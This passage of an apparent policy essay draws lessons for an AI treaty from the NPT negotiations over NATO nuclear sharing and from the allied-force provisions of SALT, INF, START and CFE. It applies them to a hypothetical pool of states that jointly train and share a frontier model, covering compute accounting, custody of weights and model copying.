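Under the footnote, the 7,500 chips held by A, B and C are not one cluster, because each controls its own chips. The joint run still counts as large-scale *development*, which Baker and colleagues define without a condition about control. Treaty drafters who want to include pools should therefore borrow the definition of development, or extend the definition of a cluster to chips whose owners have agreed to train one model.

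Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain, since a search for large data centres may overlook smaller sites that work together. They use 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that might need monitoring, and each of the three allies has fewer. Their next step is compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. For a pool, inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all the sites, because hours that are too few for a forbidden run at one site may be enough when combined.

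Another proposal, described by Scher and Thiergart, physically limits the connections between groups of 128 chips. Links inside each group would be fast, but links to the outside would be very slow, enough to send a model's answers but not its gradients. Methods like DiLoCo make the right limit harder to set because they need much less communication. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect distributed training to cause the most trouble for limits on cluster size and checks on what a cluster is computing, and less trouble for licences built into chips and checks on where chips are. They also warn that inspectors may struggle to tell how many clusters, possibly in several countries, belong to a run, and that monitoring more owners would increase privacy concerns.

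In Google's software, Douillard, Rush and colleagues log which sites contributed to each exchange, how much data each had processed and when any of them failed, so they can repeat a run bit for bit. They built the log to study hardware failures, but inspectors could use a similar one to check the allies' declared run, by repeating parts of it in a data centre that all sides trust and seeing what B and C contributed. The log would not help with undeclared runs, for which Baker and colleagues would also use intelligence, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. These need less new technology than monitoring devices on the chips. A joint run needs staff at several sites who know about the shared model, so more people could report it.

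## The NATO Multilateral Force and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Adding up the compute used in a joint training run doesn't settle whether sharing the model spreads a dangerous capability to states that lacked it. American and Soviet diplomats argued over a similar question in the 1960s, after the United States proposed a nuclear fleet that NATO allies would jointly own and crew. They agreed on Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which ban transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. Governments still disagree about which forms of sharing this ban allows.

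### A jointly owned fleet

The United States began storing nuclear weapons in Western Europe in 1954. Under an arrangement that NATO adopted in 1957, the United States kept custody of the warheads, and allies could use them only after the American president released them in a war. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces how this arrangement shaped the NPT. Alberque, who headed NATO's arms control section when he wrote it, defends the alliance's legal position but draws heavily on the diplomatic records.

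After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Europeans doubted that the United States would risk a Soviet strike on its own territory to defend them. Selezneva writes in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that several governments considered building their own nuclear weapons, and that West Germany caused the most concern. American officials hoped that a share in a common force would satisfy these allies.

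The United States proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF) in December 1960. Under the first plan, it would give NATO five submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles, and coded locks would leave the president in sole control of them. In 1963, President Kennedy changed the plan to use surface ships instead of submarines. Sailors from several countries would serve together on each ship under NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American.

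Only West Germany strongly supported the plan. France objected that it would strengthen American leadership of NATO, and Britain worried about German access to nuclear weapons. In January 1965, Britain proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF). It would combine most British bombers, the British Polaris submarines, at least as many American submarines and any forces France chose to add. Non-nuclear allies would take part only through a jointly owned group of ships with multinational crews. President Johnson concluded that no version would be acceptable to both Britain and West Germany.

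The Soviet government feared that a shared force would be a step towards a German bomb. Anatoly Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, predicted in 1963 that West Germany would first try to replace unanimity with "decision by majority", which would end the American veto. This fear had some basis. *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), an American briefing paper, names West Germany and possibly Italy as allies that had wanted to keep the option of a force that could fire by majority vote.

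### Two definitions of proliferation

The United States submitted its first draft of the NPT in August 1965. Nuclear states would promise not to transfer weapons "into the national control of any non-nuclear state", either directly or through an alliance. They would also promise not to increase the number of states and organisations "having independent power to use nuclear weapons". Because this test counts decision-makers, a German sailor on an MLF ship would not increase that number as long as the American president could refuse to fire.

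The draft even allowed some transfers of control. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 1968 note *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* explains that a new organisation could take control of nuclear weapons if the total number of nuclear powers did not rise. For example, if Britain had handed its whole arsenal to a European force and kept no independent power, the force would have replaced Britain as a nuclear power.

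The Soviet draft of September 1965 would have stopped both the MLF and the British alternative. It prohibited giving non-nuclear states, or groups of them, "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". Selezneva quotes a further clause that extended the ban to their soldiers and military units, even under an alliance's command. The German sailor would therefore breach the treaty by helping to operate the missiles, whoever had the final say over firing them. Soviet delegates complained that the American wording would allow a fleet with "hundreds of nuclear-tipped missiles".

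Each government had a reasonable argument for its definition. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that more states would seek nuclear weapons if they could not rely on NATO for protection. On this view, taking part in an alliance's defence reduces a state's motive to build its own bomb. The Soviet Union replied that the members of a force might later change its veto rule, and that by then the non-nuclear members would have experience with the weapons.

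Spurgeon Keeny of the US National Security Council pointed out in October 1965 that the Soviet wording also threatened NATO's existing arrangements. He thought the Soviets might stop trying to outlaw them if the United States gave up the MLF. The two governments reached roughly this bargain a year later.

### Control, access and the American veto

In March 1966, the United States amended its draft to make the veto explicit. It defined *control* as the "right or ability" to fire nuclear weapons without a "concurrent decision" by an existing nuclear state. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, reports this definition in a memorandum attached to *Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Johnson, 1966). The word "right" would cover a council of allies that could outvote the United States, and "ability" would cover an ally that could bypass the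 locks. The amended draft would permit a force with a working American veto, and the Soviets attacked the definition as far too large a loophole.

In June, Secretary of State Dean Rusk tried different wording, suggested by the Soviets, under which nuclear states would promise not to help others gain "physical access to nuclear weapons". His advisers soon saw that NATO allies already had such access. Allied troops transported American weapons and attached them to their own aircraft and missiles, although the United States kept legal custody and the weapons had locks.

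The American negotiator, William Foster, had just denied this in public, telling the disarmament conference in Geneva on 28 June 1966 that allies did not store, transport, aim or attach American nuclear weapons. Johnson told Rusk that the statement was untrue. The military staff who approved it had reasoned that a weapon became nuclear only when someone keyed it to fire, and until then was "a very expensive chunk of iron filled with uranium". Johnson doubted that anyone could defend this definition politically.

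Meeker found physical access too narrow as well. A non-nuclear state might gain the right to order the firing of weapons that stayed entirely in another state's custody. Nuclear weapons would then have spread even though the non-nuclear state's soldiers never touched them. A ban on transferring control would cover this case, which Johnson described as "a finger on the button".

Meeker also distinguished the power to fire nuclear weapons from the power to prevent their firing. He saw no reason for the treaty to limit a non-nuclear state's power to stop others from firing them from its territory. An ally's veto can only reduce how often the weapons are used.

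### The settlement in Articles I and II

Six American and Soviet negotiators drafted the two articles in New York in late September 1966. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed that the treaty should deal only with warheads and list only what it prohibited. The Soviets dropped the words "participate in" and their proposed bans on access, training and stationing. The Americans accepted a ban on transfers through groups of states and gave up the Multilateral Force.

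They still had to decide how to describe the recipients. Gromyko wanted the text to mention military alliances, but President Johnson and his advisers would not accept this. Selezneva credits Gromyko with proposing the eventual solution, a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers alliances without naming them.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) gives the treaty's final text. Under Article I, a nuclear state may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, "directly, or indirectly", or help a non-nuclear state to manufacture or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear states may not receive such a transfer, manufacture nuclear weapons or seek help in making them.

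This test doesn't depend on the number of nuclear powers. A state that gives away a weapon breaches Article I even if it keeps none for itself, and a veto over the weapon's use doesn't excuse the transfer. An ally may still be able to take part in decisions without breaching the treaty, because the negotiators removed the Soviet wording on participation. The treaty doesn't define "control".

Part of the MLF might have remained legal under the treaty. Rusk assured President Johnson in October 1966 that non-nuclear states could still take part in a multilateral body that did not own the warheads. In January 1967, Meeker told West German diplomats that a European community could jointly own, pay for and control nuclear-capable missiles, provided the warheads stayed under arrangements like the existing ones.

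### What the United States told its allies

Allied governments wanted to know what the new articles would allow. The State Department's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) records the questions that the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, asked Foster on 13 January. The United States later reduced the allies' questions to four and gave the Soviets its written answers on 28 April. All the answers rest on the principle that the treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit.

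#### Consultation

The Americans answered that the treaty allows allies to consult and plan together, as long as this does not transfer weapons or control over them. NATO had just created its Nuclear Planning Group for this purpose. Knappstein feared that the Soviets would use the treaty's word "indirectly" against the group. George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, explained that the word closed absurd loopholes, such as leaving a weapon in an unguarded house for someone else to take. Meeker confirmed that allies could choose targets, discuss strategy and plan for nuclear war.

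Knappstein also asked whether West Germany could have a veto over weapons fired from its soil. The Soviet embassy in Bonn had argued that a veto requires a body that exercises control, and therefore a transfer. Meeker replied that a veto is the opposite of a transfer. Knappstein wondered whether a state with a veto might also influence a decision to fire, but conceded that this reasoning was "somewhat Hegelian".

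#### Stationing

The United States could keep its weapons on allied territory because it retained custody and control. It also interpreted "nuclear weapons" to mean bombs and warheads, so it could transfer the aircraft and missiles that carry them. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, said that nobody called an F-104 fighter a nuclear weapon.

#### War

According to the American answers, stationing American nuclear weapons on allied territory involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty "would no longer be controlling". NATO needed this large exception because its plans allowed allied crews to use the weapons in wartime.

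Knappstein had asked in January about conflicts such as Vietnam, where nobody had declared war. Meeker answered that the treaty did not deal with the use of nuclear weapons at all. Under that argument, it does not matter when a war begins, but the April answer depends on a decision to go to war.

In 1966, Meeker had set out the best case for a wartime exception. He argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to limit how many governments could start a nuclear war, and that letting an ally fire a nuclear state's weapons would not add to that number once the nuclear state had decided to use them. He also cited the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions without mentioning war. The United States reads that ban as not covering the use of nuclear weapons in war. Meeker wanted American negotiators to make the exception clear to other governments, so that nobody could later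 accuse them of "false pretenses". The final Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention an exception for war.

#### A federated Europe

West German leaders cared most about the treaty's effect on European unity. The Americans told them that a united Europe that included Britain or France could keep that country's nuclear weapons. They reasoned that the new state would automatically succeed to the status of its nuclear member, so no transfer would take place.

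This answer applied only to a real state that controlled its own defence and all foreign policy related to external security, although its members could keep their domestic powers. Knappstein objected that Europe would unite gradually, over many years. Meeker replied that a defence community could not receive warheads before it became a state, and Foster added that the same applied to warheads for missile defence.

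### German objections and Soviet silence

*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), a State Department background paper, attributes West Germany's objections to its leaders' unspoken reluctance to give up nuclear arms forever without progress towards German reunification. Many of Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger's party colleagues had hoped that the MLF would restore their country's international standing. They also resented that Washington had negotiated the treaty text with Moscow before consulting its allies. Kiesinger reportedly wanted a time limit of perhaps 15 years.

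The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports two further objections. West Germany had voluntarily renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, but the treaty would turn this into an obligation to the Eastern bloc, with nothing in return. West Germany also feared that Eastern governments would use the treaty to revive their plans to remove all nuclear weapons from Central Europe.

The United States needed the Soviets not to contradict its assurances. On the question of a united Europe, Fisher proposed in *Non-Proliferation Negotiations* that the United States aim for "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction". The Soviets could hardly endorse a nuclear-armed European state, but if they publicly denied that the treaty allowed one, the negotiations would probably collapse.

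Accounts differ on how the Soviets responded to the American answers. According to Alberque, the Soviet negotiator accepted them without comment, and Soviet speakers avoided the subject later in the negotiations. French diplomats also knew of no reaction from Moscow, but they warned against treating silence as consent. Selezneva, citing a book by the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev, reports that Moscow firmly refused to be bound by one-sided interpretations. The Americans then accepted full responsibility for what they had told their allies.

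These accounts are compatible if the Soviets objected in private and stayed silent in public. Their silence would have let the Americans reassure their allies, but the two governments would not have agreed on what the treaty meant. American officials knew that the Soviets might interpret it differently. In a March 1967 briefing paper, they asked how they could be sure this would not happen and answered, "We can never be sure".

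Most other governments had no part in this exchange. The United States made its answers public in Senate hearings on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature. Diplomats and newspapers had discussed NATO's arrangements for years, so the early signatories probably knew that American weapons were in Europe, but they had less reason to know that Washington thought the treaty would lapse in a war.

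### The dispute over NATO and Belarus

The United States still keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. According to Hood, NATO trains non-nuclear allies' personnel to use them, and every member except France takes part in the Nuclear Planning Group. NATO maintains that the weapons remain under American custody and control, in full compliance with the treaty.

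Russia began accusing NATO of violations in 2014. At the treaty's 2015 review conference, Russia's representative argued that NATO breaches both articles by training servicemen from non-nuclear states and involving them in nuclear planning. Selezneva links Russia's harder line to the end of the Cold War, when Russia withdrew its nuclear weapons from allied territory and the United States did not.

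Russia has since adopted the practice it condemned. In March 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and its personnel began training Belarusians the next month. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December that the deliveries were complete. Putin defended the arrangement by pointing out that the United States had done the same for decades, and claimed that Russia was acting "without violating our obligations".

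This defence is hard to reconcile with Russia's 2015 position that training allied servicemen breaches the treaty, because by that standard Russia now breaches it too. Many of the treaty's other members apply the same standard to both alliances. They regard stationing and training as forbidden transfers, and joint decision-making or wartime use by allies as a transfer of control.

Hood tests four practices against the international rules for interpreting treaties, and reaches a firm conclusion on only one:

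| Practice | Hood's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Stationing weapons in a non-nuclear state | Unclear |
| Training its personnel to use them | Unclear |
| Planning and deciding jointly | Unclear |
| Transferring control to its personnel in wartime | Forbidden |

Hood's conclusion on war is persuasive. Articles I and II contain no exception for war, and an American statement to its own allies is weak evidence of what all the other parties accepted. On stationing and joint planning, the negotiating history supports NATO's position somewhat more than she allows, because the Soviets proposed language banning these practices and then dropped it. However, negotiators may drop a disputed term to avoid an argument, without conceding the point.

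If Hood is right about war, NATO and Belarusian crews train in peacetime for a transfer that the treaty forbids. Their governments could withdraw from the treaty first, but withdrawal requires three months' notice, so it would be of little use in a sudden crisis.

Hood thinks opponents of nuclear sharing would do better to rely on Article VI, which requires states to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. She argues that this duty prohibits sharing today, although it did not in 1968. Neither NATO nor Russia is likely to accept her argument, since both treat their sharing arrangements as lawful.

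### What the ambiguity achieved and cost

A more precise treaty might have been impossible. Foster had warned the Soviets that there would be no deal if they tried to ban NATO's existing arrangements, and Moscow could not openly approve them. The two governments could prohibit the MLF and still sign by leaving these arrangements out of the text. West Germany later joined the treaty, and NATO kept its stationed weapons and joint planning. According to the American briefing paper of March 1967, NATO was better off with the treaty and no MLF than with neither.

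The ambiguity has caused more problems over time. In the 1960s, both superpowers wanted the treaty enough to avoid a public argument about its meaning. Russia no longer has that reason for restraint, and it can cite NATO's practice to justify its own. Non-nuclear states that object to both have no agreed interpretation to enforce. The drafters of an AI treaty could use similarly ambiguous wording to get allies and rivals to sign, but they should expect the same dispute to return whenever a member finds a new way to share a model.

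### The three tests applied to a shared model

If a treaty restricted advanced models the way the NPT restricts nuclear weapons, A would count as a nuclear state, because only A had trained a model above the threshold before the pool formed. B, C and D would count as non-nuclear states. The table applies each test to several ways of sharing the finished model.

| Arrangement | American draft, 1965 | Soviet draft, 1965 | Final Articles I and II |
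|---|---|---|---|
| A stores the weights; a new use needs A and one other member | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| A stores the weights; any two members can approve a new use | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A keeps a copy in B under its own guards | Allowed | Unclear | Disputed |
| B receives a copy that it cannot run without A | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| D queries the model; A approves each use | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
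| D queries the model under a standing permission | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |

#### A's veto

The pool's agreement passes the American test because B and C cannot approve a new use of the model without A. If any two members could approve a new use, B and C could outvote A. The pool would then have independent power to use the model, as Dobrynin feared the MLF would. A might still be able to refuse in practice because it has custody of the model, but B and C would have the right to decide.

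The Soviet draft also forbids the present agreement, because B and C participate in control whenever they vote. Under the final text, their votes probably resemble the veto that West Germany wanted. B and C can block a new use if both refuse, but they cannot start one. The comparison is imperfect because A needs consent from B or C, which gives them some influence over what A does.

#### A's custody

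Custody matters most under the final text. If A gives B a copy of the weights, it has transferred the covered capability, even if B promises not to run the model without A's consent. Under the American draft, A's veto could make the same transfer legal.

The joint training run could itself break rules copied from Articles I and II, even before anyone votes or shares a copy. Article II forbids non-nuclear states to manufacture nuclear weapons, and Article I forbids nuclear states to help them. Under the copied rules, B and C may have manufactured the model with A's help, because they supplied 60% of the compute. If the allies used a training method such as DiLoCo, B and C would also have held complete copies during the run. Joint manufacture was not an issue for the MLF, because the United States would have supplied the missiles and warheads. Drafters who copied Articles I and II would have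 to decide whether allies may develop a model together if only one of them keeps it.

Under the answer on a federated Europe, a state formed by merging A, B and C could inherit A's model without a transfer if it had a common defence and foreign policy. This would not help the pool, because a joint company owned by the three would still be a recipient.

#### D's access

D's access is close to the case that worried Meeker, in which one state can order the use of weapons in another state's custody. The Soviet draft would forbid such access as participation in use. Under the 1966 American definition, whether D has control depends on A making a "concurrent decision" each time.

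That phrase suits a rare decision to fire a missile better than a service that may answer thousands of queries an hour. A could approve D's access once, or run software that blocks certain requests. Treaty drafters would have to specify whether either arrangement counts as a decision by A. If A had promised to answer every query from D, A's control would be weak even though it had sole custody.

### Weights can be copied

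The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most seriously because models can be copied. A state that gives away a warhead no longer has it, but if A sends B the joint model's weights, both states have the model. Inspectors can count the warheads at a base, whereas B could copy the model's file, which would be only about 500 gigabytes, without A's knowledge.

An exception for war would be more dangerous for models than for warheads, because an ally that received weights in a crisis could keep a copy indefinitely, while one that received warheads might return those it had not fired. The same problem affects the American test of 1965, which allowed a country to transfer nuclear weapons if it gave up its own power to use them. A country could claim to have deleted its model after passing it to the allies' pool, but nobody could be certain that the number of holders had stayed the same.

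The distinction between warheads and the vehicles that carry them also works poorly for AI. The NPT lets allies share aircraft and missiles because these cannot produce a warhead. Chips run a model much as a missile carries a warhead, but chips can also train another model. A treaty that restricted only weights would leave B and C free to train their own models.

Even D's limited access could spread the capability, because D could collect the model's answers and distil them into a smaller model of its own. Fisher's alternative draft of July 1966, attached to Johnson's memorandum, comes closer to addressing this risk than the final NPT does. It would have banned access that helped a non-nuclear state "design, develop or fabricate" nuclear weapons. A similar clause for AI could let D use A's model but require A to limit how many answers D collects and what D does with them.

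## Allied forces under SALT, INF and CFE limits

The NPT restricts which states may have nuclear weapons, but it does not limit how many the nuclear states may have. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating such limits in 1969, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They set limits only for themselves, although Britain and France, two of America's NATO allies, were building missile submarines to deter the Soviet Union.

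Negotiators usually left allied weapons out of nuclear treaties, and in one case they relied on an ally's separate promise. For tanks and other conventional weapons, they gave each alliance a single limit. A rule on pooled chips could use any of these methods.

### Compensation for British and French submarines

The first round of talks produced the *Interim Agreement* (1972), which froze the two countries' missile launchers for five years. A protocol set separate limits for submarines. The table compares these limits with the forces the Soviet Union wanted to count.

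| | Missile submarines | Launchers on them |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet limit | 62 | 950 |
| American limit | 44 | 710 |
| American submarines in May 1972 | 41 | 656 |
| American and allied submarines, in the Soviet proposal | 50 | 800 |
| Allied share of that proposal | 9 | 144 |

Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, declared that the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. Subtracting the American force leaves nine submarines with 16 launchers each, which matches the four British submarines and the five that France had built or planned. If the allies exceeded the number of submarines they had in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would claim the right to add the same number to its own fleet.

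Semenov was in effect proposing a *group ceiling*, one limit on the combined holdings of several states. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations in that statement". Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing. Semenov's statement was not binding, because the United States had rejected it.

The Soviet limit was still higher than the American one, by 18 submarines and 240 launchers. Semenov called this partial compensation for a strategic imbalance and wanted later talks to close American submarine bases abroad. Adding nine allied submarines to the American limit would have given NATO 53 submarines and 854 launchers, still fewer than the Soviet Union was allowed. Moscow could therefore treat its higher limit as an answer to the allied submarines, while Washington could tell Britain and France that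 it had not counted their submarines.

This solution depended on unequal limits, which the next treaty abandoned. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each superpower to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. It again did not count the allies' missiles.

### Why the allies stayed outside

The Soviet Union regarded any weapon that could reach its territory as strategic, whoever owned it and wherever it was. This definition covered British and French missiles, as well as American nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe. The United States refused to count either. According to *NATO's Role in Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Nuti, 2021), the dispute over the aircraft nearly broke up the SALT talks in December 1970.

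American officials understood the Soviet point. Henry Kissinger wrote to President Ford that British and French submarine missiles were "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them". Zubenko (2025) quotes him in *Beyond the Bilateral*, a study for the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute.

Britain and France had their own reasons to refuse. Their forces were much smaller than the superpowers' and still under development, so a freeze could have left them without a reliable means of retaliation. They also feared that a shared limit would tie their war plans to American decisions. President François Mitterrand objected in 1983 that two foreign countries would be discussing French submarines without France.

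Zubenko argues that Moscow used the issue mainly as leverage. Soviet diplomats pressed it less after agreeing on the main terms of SALT II in 1974, and they kept the Backfire, a bomber that the United States thought could reach America, outside the treaty's limits. But Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation in later talks, told her that the Soviet military always took the two arsenals into account when calculating what limits it could accept with the United States.

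Both accounts may be right, because a government can trade away a public demand and still add a margin to its own forces. Nazarkin was recalling events more than 30 years later, but a Russian general had said the same to parliament when it debated the START treaty. If they are right, allied forces still affected the balance even though the text left them out. The omission only spared the superpowers from having to agree on how much an allied missile should count.

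The equivalent for A, B and C would be a treaty between A and a rival that counted A's 3,000 chips but not the 4,500 more it could use through its allies. The rival would know about those chips and would probably ask for a higher limit for itself without saying why.

### Circumvention and transfers

A treaty that does not cover allies needs some protection against a party moving its surplus weapons to them. In Article XII of SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), each party promises not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner".

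This *non-circumvention clause* is narrower than a ban on transfers. An American sale of 16 missiles to Britain would clearly breach a ban on transfers, but under Article XII the Soviet Union would also have to show that the sale circumvented the American limit. The United States could answer that it was helping Britain replace old missiles, as it had promised years before.

European governments worried that even the narrower clause might stop the United States from deploying a new generation of cruise missiles in Europe. Nuti reports that Washington promised to consult them about the wording and that they accepted the principle only "grudgingly". In October 1979, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British government was satisfied with American assurances about Article XII, and a minister replied that British interests were safeguarded (Hansard, 1979). The clause was never really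 tested, because the United States did not ratify SALT II.

#### The Trident exception in START

The superpowers chose a stricter rule in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). In the first *Agreed Statement* annexed to it, they promised not to transfer treaty-limited weapons to other states, but exempted "any patterns of cooperation" that already existed when they signed.

According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, only one pattern of cooperation qualified. The United States was selling Britain the Trident II submarine missile and would support it for years afterwards. American negotiators told the Soviets in December 1989 that they would accept no restrictions on this cooperation and that START did not apply to British forces.

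The two countries' missiles were hard to separate by location because the United States would store and prepare Britain's spare missiles at an American base in Georgia, and Britain would use American test facilities. The negotiators therefore distinguished the missiles by where they were launched. Any missile fired from American soil counted as American and had to comply with START, but a British missile fired from a British submarine was not covered by START, even if American equipment tracked it. Britain could also choose how many warheads to put on its missiles without changing the number that START assigned to the American version.

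The Soviet negotiator said he was satisfied with these assurances. Both sides knew exactly which programme the exception covered, and the United States had to notify the Soviet Union of each transfer under it. The negotiators also met part of Semenov's 1972 demand by banning permanent bases for strategic weapons outside national territory, although submarines could still visit foreign ports.

The exception let the United States keep selling missiles to Britain and did not limit how many Britain could buy. That was tolerable because Britain had only a few submarines and each missile was expensive. A treaty that exempted A's existing practice of sharing models with B would allow far more, since it could cover every later model, however capable. The drafters could instead exempt the existing joint model by name and the chips A had already supplied.

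### The Pershing IA missiles

The superpowers negotiated limits on shorter-range nuclear missiles separately, in talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO planned to deploy 572 American missiles in response, and wanted a treaty that treated the two superpowers equally and excluded British and French forces.

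The Soviet Union at first demanded enough SS-20s to match British and French forces, and in 1982 it proposed a limit of 162, its count of British and French missiles. But 162 SS-20s would carry 486 warheads, each with its own target, while a British or French missile of the time could attack only one target. Counting missiles therefore favoured the Soviet Union, since counting targets would have allowed it only about 54 SS-20s.

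Mikhail Gorbachev gradually gave up the demand. In 1985 he proposed separate talks with Britain and France, and in January 1986 he asked only that they not expand their arsenals. By 1987 he was telling his defence minister that there would be no war with either country. The superpowers could then agree to eliminate their missiles in this class.

The last obstacle to the INF Treaty was West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles from the 1960s. West Germany owned the missiles, but the United States kept custody of their nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to include the missiles, and the West German government wanted them left out.

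#### A German missile with an American warhead

The United States, Britain and France argued that West Germany's missiles belonged to a third country, so a bilateral treaty should not cover them. This was a fair reading of a treaty that limited missiles and not warheads. But it was hard to reconcile with Washington's position on the NPT, which was that West Germany could have such missiles only because the warheads were American. A Soviet negotiator could reply that West Germany had nuclear arms if the whole weapon was German, and that the treaty should cover the weapon if it was American.

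Each side chose the component that suited it. Similarly, if B owned the chips and its ally A held the model weights, A could say the system belonged to B in talks on hardware and to A in talks on models.

Britain was concerned that if the superpowers could limit a German weapon in a treaty Germany had not signed, they might do the same to British missiles. Zubenko reports that Britain therefore saw removing the German missiles as a way to avoid the precedent, although it worried about weakening NATO's deterrent.

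#### Kohl's promise

Chancellor Helmut Kohl ended the dispute in August 1987 by publicly promising to dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The promise depended on the INF Treaty being ratified and on both sides keeping to its timetable. West Germany signed no agreement with the Soviet Union. The superpowers signed the treaty that December, and West Germany scrapped the missiles by 1991.

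Kohl's promise outside the treaty let each government keep its legal position. The Soviets got the missiles removed, though Kohl had never formally agreed to negotiate over them. The commitment was weaker, however, because the Soviet Union had no treaty with West Germany that it could enforce and had to trust the Americans to keep their warheads away from any replacement missiles.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The missiles were few and easy to see, and Nuti notes that their manufacturer had already decided to stop making spare parts by 1992. They could not be used as nuclear weapons without American warheads. A similar promise from B to stop running A's model would be credible only if B had never held a copy of the weights.

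### One limit for each alliance

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had group ceilings on conventional weapons under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990. The treaty limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks in this area, however many members it had.

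The negotiators also limited any one state to 13,300 tanks, about two thirds of its group's ceiling of 20,000. Without this limit, the Soviet Union could have taken almost all of its group's tanks and left its neighbours with hardly any.

The members of each group then divided the total among themselves and notified the other side of the result. The Warsaw Pact's members agreed on these national entitlements in Budapest two weeks before the signing:

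| Eastern group | Tanks | Share of the group's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 13,150 | 66% |
| Poland | 1,730 | 9% |
| Bulgaria | 1,475 | 7% |
| Czechoslovakia | 1,435 | 7% |
| Romania | 1,375 | 7% |
| Hungary | 835 | 4% |
| Total | 20,000 | 100% |

East Germany is missing because the month before it had joined West Germany, which was in the other group. NATO's members claimed 19,142 of the 20,000 tanks they were allowed. Germany had the largest share, with 4,166, followed by the United States, with 4,006 in Europe. Neither came close to the limit for a single state, so that limit restricted only the Soviet Union.

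A state could increase its entitlement only if its group had room. If Hungary wanted 100 more tanks, other members of the eastern group had to give up 100 between them. The Soviet Union could gain at most 150 this way before it reached the limit of 13,300. Each alliance could redivide its total as its members' needs changed without reopening the treaty, and the other side did not have to care how it did so.

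### What failed when the Warsaw Pact dissolved

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the CFE treaty had entered into force. The treaty's two groups of states remained legally in place because it defined them by the alliance treaties their members had signed. Poland and Hungary therefore still shared a ceiling with the Soviet Union, although they were no longer its allies.

The Soviet Union itself broke up that December. Its successors with territory in the treaty area had to divide its entitlement of 13,150 tanks, and agreed on shares in Tashkent in May 1992. Russia took 6,400, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800, and four smaller states shared the remaining 870. This part of the system worked well because the entitlement was a number, which the successors could divide without changing the total.

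The group itself worked less well, because its rule for exchanging entitlements was designed for members that planned their defence together. If Russia wanted more tanks, it would now have had to ask its former allies to give up some of theirs, and several of them wanted protection from Russia.

NATO's enlargement in March 1999 made the problem obvious. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the western alliance but stayed in the treaty's eastern group. The Czech share of Czechoslovakia's tanks was 957, so the entitlements of NATO's members now came to

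19,142 + 1,730 + 835 + 957 = 22,664 tanks.

This was 2,664 more than the ceiling for an alliance, yet no country had broken the treaty. Russia had 6,400, less than a third of NATO's total. The treaty was meant to balance two alliances, but it now permitted an imbalance because its groups no longer matched the actual alliances.

### National and territorial ceilings

Thirty states signed an adapted version of the treaty in Istanbul in November 1999. This version replaced the group ceilings with two limits for each state. The *national ceiling* covered a state's own weapons anywhere in the treaty area. The *territorial ceiling* covered all the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on its soil, including those of foreign forces.

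An American tank in Germany would therefore have counted under both the American national ceiling and the German territorial one. Germany could have about 3,400 tanks of its own and 4,700 in total on its territory, which left room for about 1,300 foreign ones. Poland set both ceilings at the same level, so if it kept all the tanks it was allowed, its allies could not permanently station any there.

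National ceilings no longer depended on alliance membership, so a state could change alliances without affecting the count. Neither the ceilings nor Russia could prevent NATO from growing. The territorial ceilings addressed a more specific Russian concern, that NATO would move large forces into its new members' territory.

Many states could temporarily exceed their territorial ceilings by 153 tanks, or by 459 in exceptional circumstances, so that allies could help one another in a crisis. Foreign forces needed the host state's consent to be present.

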